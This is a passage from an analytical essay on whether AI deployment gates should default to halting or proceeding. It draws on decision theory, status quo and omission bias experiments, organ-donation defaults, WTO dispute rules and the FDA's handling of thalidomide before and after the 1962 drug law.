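| Three default-proceed gates, independent tests | 11 | 56 |
| Three default-proceed gates, one shared test | 30 | 19 |

Three default-halt gates stop nearly every dangerous model, but they also hold more than three quarters of the safe ones. Three default-proceed gates with independent tests do better than one default-halt gate unless H/D is above about 56. A company could reasonably choose the three default-proceed gates if its tests were independent, but if all three gates rely on the same test report, the second and third add nothing.

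Most cases fall between independent and identical. In the earlier example, each test missed 20 of every 100 dangerous models. Suppose 10 of those 20 passed the first test by chance and the other 10 have an ability that the testers' method cannot bring out. A second test by the same method will miss the latter 10 again, plus about 1 of the 10 that passed by chance. About 11 dangerous models in 100 then pass both tests, compared with 4 if the tests were independent. The probability of danger after two clean results is 0.72% instead of 0.26%, assuming false alarms are still independent. A third and fourth test by the same method would hardly reduce the 11.

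Drug trials have a similar problem when they measure surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks. Manski (2007) notes in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* that recruiting more patients does not correct the resulting errors. At a deployment gate, a second team with different methods is more useful than a second run by the first team.

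Risk also accumulates over many releases. A model with a 0.26% chance of being dangerous is well below the 1% cutoff, but if 100 such models are released and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 23%.

### Developers who respond to the gate

These calculations assume that the same 1,000 models arrive whatever the rules are. In reality, a developer can read the rules before deciding whether to submit a model. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) analyses this choice for drug companies and shows that a regulator can deter bad applicants by committing in advance to a sufficiently strict test.

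Suppose a company knows that its product is bad. Testing costs c, approval would bring a profit of b, and a bad product passes with probability α. Submitting the product earns α × b − c on average, so the company won't submit it if α is below c/b. The regulator doesn't need to know how many bad products exist, which is useful because the supply may be almost unlimited. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) gives the example of school reforms. Anyone could invent thousands of worthless ones and hope that a trial makes one look good by chance.

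In a 2017 lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov estimated the deterrent level for drugs. The last and largest stage of trials cost about $119 million on average, and an approved drug brought in about $802 million, so a false-pass rate below 14.9% would deter the makers of a useless drug. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, which earns about 5.5 times as much, the rate would have to be below 2.7%.

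The default affects deterrence because it changes the false-pass rate. In the group of 1,000 models, a dangerous model passes 10% of the time under default halt and 60% of the time under default proceed. If a developer expects $400 million in profit from deploying a model it knows is dangerous, default halt deters it from submitting the model only if testing costs more than $40 million, and default proceed only if testing costs more than $240 million. If testing costs $2 million, the false-pass rate must be below 0.5% to deter the developer.

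Tetenov points out that if one attempt loses money on average, repeated attempts do too, as long as the applicant pays the full cost each time. That condition would not hold for an AI developer that could adjust its model slightly and rerun the test for almost nothing. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

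*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this argument to AI and warns that a publicly known false-pass rate gives providers a reason to train and submit many borderline or bad models. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) finds that companies could exploit some US drug approval routes when a drug's profits are high enough. But *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows that a test should not be much stricter than needed to deter bad applicants, because once they stay away, a stricter test only rejects more good products.

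The developer of a dangerous AI model, unlike the maker of a useless drug, may sincerely believe the product is safe. Tetenov extends the result to applicants who are unsure about their product, under additional assumptions, but deterrence still depends on what the applicant believes, so it doesn't protect against dangers the developer hasn't imagined.

The rules also affect how much evidence applicants produce. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), applicants choose the size of their trial by comparing the expected benefit with the cost of each additional participant. Henry and Ottaviani let the applicant decide after every new piece of evidence whether to continue, apply or give up. The applicant pays for the research and wants approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator that gains from good products and loses from bad ones makes the final decision. If forced to decide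 at once, the evaluator uses the same cutoff as above, so with H/D at 99 it approves a product that is at least 99% likely to be safe.

In the first of their three arrangements, the applicant may ask only once and the evaluator must answer yes or no. The applicant therefore stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for a yes. If testing is free and unlimited, all 950 safe models among the 1,000 get through, along with 9.6 dangerous ones on average, so exactly 1% of the approved models are dangerous. The evaluator's expected loss is 9.6 × 99D, or about 950D. It would lose the same amount by rejecting every model, so it gains nothing from the testing.

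In the second arrangement, the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. It demands more than 99% because it does not pay for the tests. This higher standard makes the applicant give up sooner on products with disappointing early results, some of which are safe. In the third arrangement, the evaluator announces a fixed standard beforehand and keeps to it. The best fixed standard is lower than the one the evaluator would demand in the second arrangement, and both sides do at least as well as they would there.

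If testing and delay cost nothing, the fixed standard is best for society because it leads to full information and no errors. Once testing is expensive enough, the first arrangement does better, because applicants keep testing longer after bad news and apply sooner after good news. Henry and Ottaviani count the applicant's profit as part of social welfare, which favours this conclusion.

In all three arrangements, approval requires the evaluator's agreement, so the comparison is between versions of default halt. The comparison suggests that a default-halt gate should publish its standard in advance and not raise it when a developer comes close to meeting it. The model assumes that the evaluator sees all the results, or at least knows how long the research lasted and can verify what the applicant shows it. A developer that ran a test ten times and reported only the best run would violate that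 assumption.

### When nobody knows the odds

The cutoff rule needs a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one for AI models. Some industries do set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that American aviation guidance allows no more than a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases by themselves. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

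Experience at the gate may not provide the missing prior. As Tetenov observes, when a test deters bad applicants, the regulator sees only those who still apply. A regulator could see a long run of harmless submissions and conclude that the gate is unnecessary, even though the submissions are harmless because the gate deters bad applicants.

H may be even harder to estimate. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe with no upper limit, D / (D + H) falls to zero and the rule holds every model forever, because no finite number of clean tests can bring p down to zero. But one could argue that the held model might have prevented a catastrophe, which would make D unlimited too, and the formula would then give no answer. A decider has to bound both D and H to use the formula.

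One way to decide without p is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) confirms, for the problems it studies, an old objection that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. At a deployment gate, this would mean default halt with no way for the developer to meet the burden of proof.

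Manski recommends minimax regret instead. Regret is how far a choice's result falls short of the best result possible given the facts. The rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the developer can release the model to a fraction f of users. If the model is dangerous, the regret is f × H. If it is safe, the regret is (1 − f) × D. Raising f increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at f = D / (D + H).

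This is the same expression as the cutoff, but here it gives the share of users who should get the model. When H is three times D, a quarter of users get it, and the largest possible regret is 0.75 × D, compared with D for a complete hold and 3 × D for a full release. When H is 99 times D, only 1% get it, and the largest regret is 0.99 × D, which is hardly better than a complete hold.

Manski would recalculate the share as evidence arrives. In one invented example, patients given the standard treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about a new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5. Under the rule, 30% of patients get the new drug at first. As the yearly death rates come in, the share goes to 28%, 35%, 50% and 98%, and reaches 100% in the fifth year, when the drug has proved better. For real drugs, Manski proposes temporary licences that let a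 company sell a limited quantity while longer trials continue.

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers could do something similar by limiting the number of users and raising the limit as results arrive. Manski's formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of people treated, which is reasonable for the side effects of a drug. If one malicious user is enough to cause most of the harm, limiting access to a random 1% of users may remove much less than 99% of the risk, so the company would have to choose those users carefully. A company that publishes the model's weights can't limit access this way, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

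## Evidence that defaults change what people and committees decide

An ideal decision-maker would release the same models under either default, but real people often keep whatever option is already in place. Psychologists and economists distinguish status quo bias from omission bias. Status quo bias means favoring the current state of affairs more than its merits justify. Omission bias means preferring harm from inaction to harm from action, even when acting would do less harm. Either bias could make a gate's default affect the outcome even when someone does decide.

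The experiments described here involved students, consumers and employees, not people deciding whether to release an AI model. Applying the results to AI gates is therefore an inference.

### Keeping what is already there

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, mostly first-year business students. Each question asked the student to decide as someone else, such as an investor or a public official. In the neutral version of one question, the student had inherited a large sum and had to choose an investment. In other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments, and switching cost almost nothing. Each student saw only one version of a question.

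Most options did better when they were already in place. For example, when four ways of dividing a budget were all new, 18% of students chose a 70–30 split. When 70–30 was the existing split, 52% chose it. Most gaps were smaller, and 31 of 54 comparisons were statistically significant at a lenient 10% level. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that:

Share choosing an option as the status quo ≈ 0.177 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version.

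By Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula, an option that half the students would choose in the neutral version would be chosen by about 59% if it were the status quo. Suppose the same formula held for a committee in which 40% of members would favour releasing a model if neither choice were the status quo. About 51% would favour release if release were the status quo, but only about a third would if holding the model were the status quo. A majority vote would therefore release the model in the first case and hold it in the second. This is a large extrapolation from hypothetical questions with no money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser apply their result to elections in the same way, and call that example a metaphor.

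The bias was weaker when people had strong preferences. By the formula, an option with 10% support in the neutral version gains 16 percentage points when it is the status quo, while one with 80% support gains only 4. At a deployment gate, the bias would probably matter most when test results are inconclusive and few reviewers have a firm view.

The status quo can also influence a decision without determining it. In another question, students acted as a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and nearby farmers. The previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. The students gave the town an average of 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively, so raising the starting point by 200,000 raised the average allocation by about 50,000.

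People may become attached to their own earlier choices too. Students running an imaginary airline chose a fleet for one year and then for the next, with no charge for switching. In the clearest version, 62% chose a large fleet when a bad economic forecast came in the first year, and 79% did when it came in the second, after a good year in which most had already chosen a large fleet. One of the three other versions supported this finding, and two had no significant result. If reviewers behave similarly, a committee that has cleared a model for internal use may be slow to change its mind at the next gate.

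Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. In 1986, Harvard employees who had enrolled in a health plan before 1980 were two to four times as likely as new enrollees of similar age to be in the old dominant plan. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of the earlier enrollees were in that plan, compared with 22.7% of the new ones. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. Some who stayed may have had good reasons, such as keeping their doctor. When the same insurer offered a cheaper plan that preserved the choice of doctor, existing members moved to it in significant numbers.

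The questionnaire findings have largely been replicated. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants and found strong support for the bias in three of the four, including the budget question.

### Preferring harm by omission

The standard example of omission bias is a vaccine that can itself kill. In one version, from the page *Omission bias*, a person has a 10% chance of dying from a coming flu. A vaccine would prevent that flu but carries a 5% risk of death. Some people would rather not take the vaccine, even though it halves the risk of death.

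In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) found that people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child even when the vaccine was much less likely than the disease to cause death. They were even more reluctant when told that the deaths from the vaccine would occur in a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show whether the child was in it.

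This additional reluctance is relevant to AI because reviewers often know that a better test could exist but do not have it, so they might hold a model back more often than the probability of danger justifies. Ritov and Baron considered whether people assumed that the child was in the risk group, and concluded that this could not explain the effect.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute this line of research, questioning both the "omission" and the "bias". Both are hard to establish outside the laboratory. A parent who believes that a vaccine is more dangerous than the disease may be wrong, but that belief is enough to explain refusing the vaccine, without any preference for inaction.

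The default at a deployment gate determines which choice is an omission. Under default halt, a reviewer who does nothing harms the people who would have benefited from the model. If a dangerous model is released under default proceed because the deadline passed, the reviewer can say that nobody approved it. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, would therefore strengthen either default.

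### Organ donors on paper and in hospitals

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. An opt-in rule makes people donors only if they register, while an opt-out rule, also called presumed consent, makes them donors unless they register an objection. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that teachers of the subject often show a chart comparing the two rules, taken from a 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein.

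Johnson and Goldstein ran an online experiment with 161 people. Some imagined moving to a state where residents were not organ donors by default, and 42% of them chose to be donors. In a state where residents were donors by default, 82% chose to remain donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed to donate. Compared with having no default, the opt-out default made little difference, while the opt-in default cut agreement by nearly half. Changing the answer took one click, so effort is unlikely to explain the gap.

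In the chart's four opt-in European countries, between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to donate organs. In the opt-out countries, the share who had not objected ranged from 86% to over 99%. The Netherlands, an opt-in country with 15.8 million people, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, yet its rate was only 27.5%.

These percentages measure legal status, so a person who has never thought about donation counts as a donor in an opt-out country. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and medical facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%. Another team, using a different group of countries, estimated an increase of 56%. Countries choose their own laws, so unmeasured differences in attitudes or hospital practices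 may account for part of either figure.

A registered donor's organs may never reach a patient, because relatives object, no recipient matches or doctors hesitate to rely on presumed consent. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs. Similarly, a default-halt rule at a deployment gate would prevent little harm if staff could easily get exceptions.

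### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations:

- Effort: keeping the default takes less thought or work than changing it.
- Implied endorsement: people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Endowment: people treat the default as something they already have, so they see switching as giving it up. Losses usually feel larger than gains of the same size, which makes the alternative look worse than it would from a neutral starting point.

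A meta-analysis combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people in total, that each compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. Opt-out defaults increased the choice of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a statistically significant increase in people choosing the default, 2 showed a significant decrease, and 10 were not significant. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices.

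Two trained coders then judged how strongly each explanation would apply in each study, given its design. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no significant difference, but few of the studies varied it much. In real institutions it can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The coders were also guessing at what participants had thought, so these results are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed one factor at a time would provide.

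All three explanations could apply at a deployment gate. Objecting may require a long written case, which makes it easier to stay silent. Reviewers may read a launch plan signed by the chief executive as a recommendation. Once customers have been promised a model, holding it back can feel like taking it away. The second effect would be weaker if reviewers distrusted the executive, since people follow a default less when they doubt the intentions of whoever chose it.

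### How much of the effect is real

Published studies may exaggerate default effects because researchers and journals tend to leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this in their meta-analysis and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. They warn that one of their checks is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. Johnson, whose organ donation study helped make defaults famous, co-wrote the meta-analysis.

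Publication bias is a more serious problem in the wider research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04.

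Defaults belong to a group that Maier and colleagues call "structure" interventions. The average effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether there was any average effect. Using only the most precise result from each study gave an estimate of 0.23, and the evidence then favoured an effect by about three to one. The group also includes other changes to the options, so neither figure is an estimate for defaults alone.

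Other researchers object to relying on a single average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, stress how much the effects differ, and the research-methods blog Data Colada argues that the original and corrected averages are both meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction methods behind the near-zero results assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results are missing. The published results alone cannot distinguish that explanation from one in which most nudges do a little good, a few do a lot, and not many backfire.

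Government trials are less prone to publication bias because the agencies record every result. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", covering more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the journal average to 3.2 points.

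DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, so these trials do not show that defaults have small effects. Most of the nudges were letters, emails and reminders. The agencies could seldom change a default, and DellaVigna and Linos say defaults tend to have larger effects. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about the 27-point average, because it comes from the kind of research literature in which they found inflated figures.

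The evidence that defaults often influence choices is fairly strong, because it includes both repeated experiments and real decisions. The size of the effect in a new setting is much harder to predict. Someone designing a gate should expect the default to matter but has no good basis for assuming that it will change any particular share of decisions.

### A committee that reversed its default

Defaults can also matter for reasons unrelated to psychology. In international trade law, for example, governments kept a requirement for consensus but reversed the outcome when consensus was not reached.

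Until 1995, governments brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel of experts heard each case and wrote a report, which had no legal force until the member governments adopted it by consensus. Consensus meant that no government present objected, so the losing government could block the ruling against it. Governments that lost often let rulings through anyway, partly because they might later want others to accept a ruling in their favour.

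The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this system in 1995. Its members adopt a panel's report unless one side appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. Rejection therefore requires the winning government's agreement, which made adoption practically automatic.

| | GATT | WTO from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs consensus | Adopting the ruling | Rejecting the ruling |
| If members disagree | The ruling has no legal force | The ruling takes effect |
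| Who can secure that outcome alone | Any member that opposes the ruling, including the loser | Any member that supports the ruling, including the winner |

The WTO also introduced firmer deadlines and a right of appeal, so the new default was not the only change. But the default's effect on adoption follows from the voting rule. Even rational governments would behave differently under the two systems, because a government that loses a case has different interests from one that wins. Defaults would not affect an ideal decider who weighs both kinds of error alone, but they can affect a committee whose members want different things, especially if one member can block a decision.

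The WTO's Appellate Body showed how a default at one stage can undo the default at another. The body had seven seats, and three members heard each appeal. Appointing a member required consensus, and the United States, which complained that the body had exceeded its powers, blocked appointments as members' terms ended. In December 2019, the terms of two of the last three members expired, leaving one member, too few to hear an appeal.

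WTO rules do not allow members to adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Once the appeals body could no longer hear cases, a losing government could again block a report indefinitely by appealing, even though the formal rule still favoured adoption. In 2020, a group of members set up a temporary arbitration arrangement to hear appeals among themselves.

An AI gate could fail in the same way. Suppose a company may not release a model until an outside panel clears it, and the company and a regulator must agree on the panel's members. If either refuses to agree, there is no panel and no release. If the release instead proceeds unless the panel objects, the company could get its model out by refusing every candidate. The default also needs a rule for vacant seats, such as keeping members on until they are replaced.

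### The unreleased model or the scheduled launch

The written default at a gate may differ from what reviewers regard as the status quo. For a government agency seeing a model for the first time, the status quo is probably that the public does not have it. But if the company's staff have used the model for months and its sales team has promised it to customers, reviewers inside the company may regard the launch as the status quo and a delay as the change.

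Suppose a model called Heron reaches a default-halt gate, and the meeting agenda reads "Confirm Heron launch, 1 June". A reviewer with doubts may then feel obliged to justify a delay, which shifts some of the burden of proof from the developer to the reviewer. "Decide whether to release Heron" would be more neutral.

The status quo can also change as a model passes through several gates. Holding a model back before a limited preview changes nothing for people outside the company, but withdrawing it afterward takes it away from people who use it. Earlier models can set a starting point too, much as the previous commissioner's allocation did in the water question. If the last model went to every customer with a certain set of filters, reviewers may start from those terms and make small adjustments, even if different terms would suit the new model better.

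Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire always named an alternative to the status quo, whereas in daily life people may not realise that they have a choice. Developers could easily overlook the choice in internal deployment, which has no release dates to prompt a review.

Expert reviewers could be more or less biased than the students. Experts may have stronger views about the evidence, so the default should influence them less. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected more bias in real organisations, where people have defended their past choices in public and colleagues may press them to leave things as they are. Knowing about the bias may not help much. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with their students, most students accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves.

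A company could measure the effect of defaults on its own reviewers by showing them evidence from past releases, with names removed, and randomly assigning each reviewer one of three questions: whether to confirm a planned launch, whether to lift an existing hold, or whether to release the model. Differences between the groups' answers would show how much the framing mattered. The result might understate the pressure before a real launch, because the reviewers would know that nothing depended on their answers.

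Another option is to require every reviewer to record a yes or a no. The gate would still need a default, because some reviewers may be undecided. When Virginia required residents to state a choice about organ donation, about 24% of the first million people asked said they were undecided.

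## American drug approval before and after thalidomide

In 1962 the United States reversed the default for new medicines. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, had not acted by a deadline. Since then, the company has had to wait until the FDA approves the drug.

### The 60-day rule

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it was in effect. The application had to include full reports of the company's safety tests. The government could refuse the application or give notice that it needed longer, up to a limit of 180 days. If it did neither, the application took effect on the 60th day after filing, so the default was to proceed.

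The government had to refuse an application if the tests did not show that the drug was safe, or if it had too little information to tell. The text of the Act put the burden of proof on the company unless the FDA stayed silent, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a reviewer who had to prove a drug unsafe to reject it.

Once an application took effect, the burden of proof moved to the government. Before suspending the application, the government had to offer the company a hearing and find either that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or that the application contained a false statement. If the government missed the deadline for acting on an application, the drug could go on sale and was then harder to remove.

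### Frances Kelsey and the thalidomide application

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA on 1 August 1960. About a month later she received an application from the William S. Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on the European market since about 1957. In an interview that the FDA later published, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors gave it to the newest reviewer because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy. The agency had only about a dozen medical officers to review applications, some of them half-time. It sent reviewers a reminder on the 59th day of every application, and Kelsey had heard that a drug had once won approval because somebody forgot the deadline.

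A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each reviewed part of the file, and a serious gap in any part was enough to hold the drug. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in the translated documents. The pharmacologist noted that animals tolerated large doses but absorbed the drug poorly, which left its safety in doubt. Kelsey found that the file's roughly 30 doctors' reports did not support the company's claims, and that many were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Warsh (2018) stresses this teamwork, which the popular story of one woman against a powerful company tends to leave out.

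On 10 November, with the 60 days nearly over, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, according to Scientific American. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found new gaps, and the period restarted again. If the agency had instead postponed the original application, even the longest postponement would have ended in early March 1961. By repeatedly finding the file incomplete, the agency kept the drug off the market for more than a year without formally refusing the application.

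An agency short of time could abuse this power, as in the hypothetical 30-day gate described earlier, but FDA customs limited the risk. Reviewers had to name specific faults, and Kelsey considered it unsporting to set a file aside and declare it incomplete at the last moment.

The extra time allowed new evidence to emerge. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, investigated and suggested that poor diet might be a cause, but the reviewers were not persuaded. They reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months, so they asked for evidence about its safety in pregnancy.

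Merrell's only study of thalidomide in pregnant women covered late pregnancy. The company would not run another, though it offered to print a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought its own investigators to a meeting to press its case. They stopped criticizing the FDA when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, a question nobody had the data to answer. Kelsey said later that the agency's objections had been largely theoretical and based on the fact that "there was no evidence that it was safe".

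On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

If the FDA had stayed silent in November 1960, Merrell could have begun selling thalidomide that month, in time for the Christmas season, when it expected its best sales. The drug would have been on the American market for more than a year before the German withdrawal. West Germans were taking about a million doses a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of babies harmed worldwide at more than 10,000. The letter about nerve damage would have reached Kelsey about three months after sales began, and the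 FDA would then have had to prove the drug unsafe to stop them.

Thalidomide did reach some Americans, because the 60-day gate covered sales and the rules on testing were loose. Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 doctors but gave the FDA a list of only 30 or 40 investigators. It told some of the unlisted doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much about records. The FDA obtained the full list in April 1962 and sent inspectors to each doctor. The inspectors linked ten cases of deformed limbs to Merrell's trial supplies and at least seven to thalidomide from abroad. Kelsey thought there were probably few others, but the records were too poor to establish how many pregnancies had ended early.

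### What the 1962 law changed

Congress had been arguing about drug reform for years, mostly over expensive medicines that might not work. Opposition to reform collapsed after newspapers reported how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* allowed a company to sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it. The agency has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the application or offer a hearing. If the agency misses that deadline, the drug stays off the market.

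| Situation | 1938 law | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA has not acted by the deadline | The company may sell the drug | The company must wait |
| The tests do not show whether the drug is safe | The FDA must refuse it | The FDA must refuse it |
| Nobody has shown that the drug works | No ground for refusal | The FDA must refuse it |
| New evidence raises doubts about a drug already on sale | The FDA must show that the drug is unsafe | The FDA need only find that the drug is no longer shown to be safe |

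Applicants had carried the burden of proving safety since 1938, so the reform changed that burden less than people often suppose. Congress added a burden of proving effectiveness by "substantial evidence", which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Testimonials like those in Merrell's file would not meet that standard.

Congress also applied the new burden to old products. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* records that the agency had to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938. In one dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a company selling products made with a citrus extract offered no well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its approvals without having to prove that the products were useless.

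### Why human trials can still start without approval

The FDA still uses default proceed at an earlier gate. Before testing a new drug on people, a company files an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial. The rule was still in the Code in January 2025.

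One reason for the difference is exposure. An early trial typically involves dozens of volunteers, who know the drug is unproven. The sponsor knows who they are, keeps records and must report alarming side effects at once. A drug on general sale may reach millions of people, many of whom nobody monitors closely.

The FDA can also stop a trial more easily than it can retrieve a drug from the public. Merrell sent its first warning letters about thalidomide in December 1961 and did not report a completed recall until July 1962, although it was dealing with little more than 1,000 doctors. A recall from every pharmacy and medicine cabinet in the country would have been much harder.

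Trials also produce information that waiting would not, as exploratory oil wells do in Fisher and Hanemann's argument. Animal tests can narrow the uncertainty, but somebody eventually has to take the drug to find out what it does in people.

In its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA said that in the first phase of testing it would review only the volunteers' safety and leave the scientific design to the company. One critic objected that nobody can judge a trial's safety without judging its design. The FDA accepted that a few poor studies might go ahead, but thought this unlikely and wanted to avoid impeding early research. In later phases it could stop a study for bad design, but only if the plan was "clearly deficient". The agency said it had deliberately placed a substantial burden on itself.

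Companies asked for 48 hours' warning of a hold, and asked that most holds not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused. Its reviewers had only 30 days to examine a new trial, and a company could later change the trial substantially without telling them first. Default proceed protects people at this gate only because a reviewer who sees a danger can object quickly and the objection takes effect immediately.

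The FDA reverses the default again for some trials. Researchers sometimes need to test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as those who are unconscious. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement for an IND* (1987) forbids starting such a trial without the agency's written authorisation. The FDA must answer within 30 days, but its silence does not count as permission.

### What the stricter gate cost

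The best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that from 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a chemical formula new to the market. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962 on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted that companies would introduce about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than they actually did. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

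Peltzman's model rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounts for almost all of that earlier fall, but whatever caused it could also have continued afterwards. A worldwide shortage of new ideas cannot easily explain the whole change, however, because the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

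McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the paper in the same journal. The economists Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that regulation had been a major cause of higher costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. According to a 1977 essay from the Cato Institute, policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to measure whether the FDA was too cautious.

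The 1962 law also required proof of effectiveness and put trials under FDA control. The paper cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of default halt, so Peltzman's figure, even if right, does not measure the cost of default halt alone. Under the old default, too, a company in 1961 had to wait if an alert reviewer handled its application. Peltzman also left the law's effect on drug safety out of the calculation, so the figure omits any benefit the law may have had in keeping another drug like thalidomide off the market.

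Delay can still cause very large losses when a product is good and the need is urgent. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines can influence an agency even when a missed deadline does not release the product. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet these targets, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out.

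Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. They initially reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others later had severe safety problems, defined as withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label.

The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but replied that the agency's records had also omitted many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The corrected ratio is three, down from nearly five.

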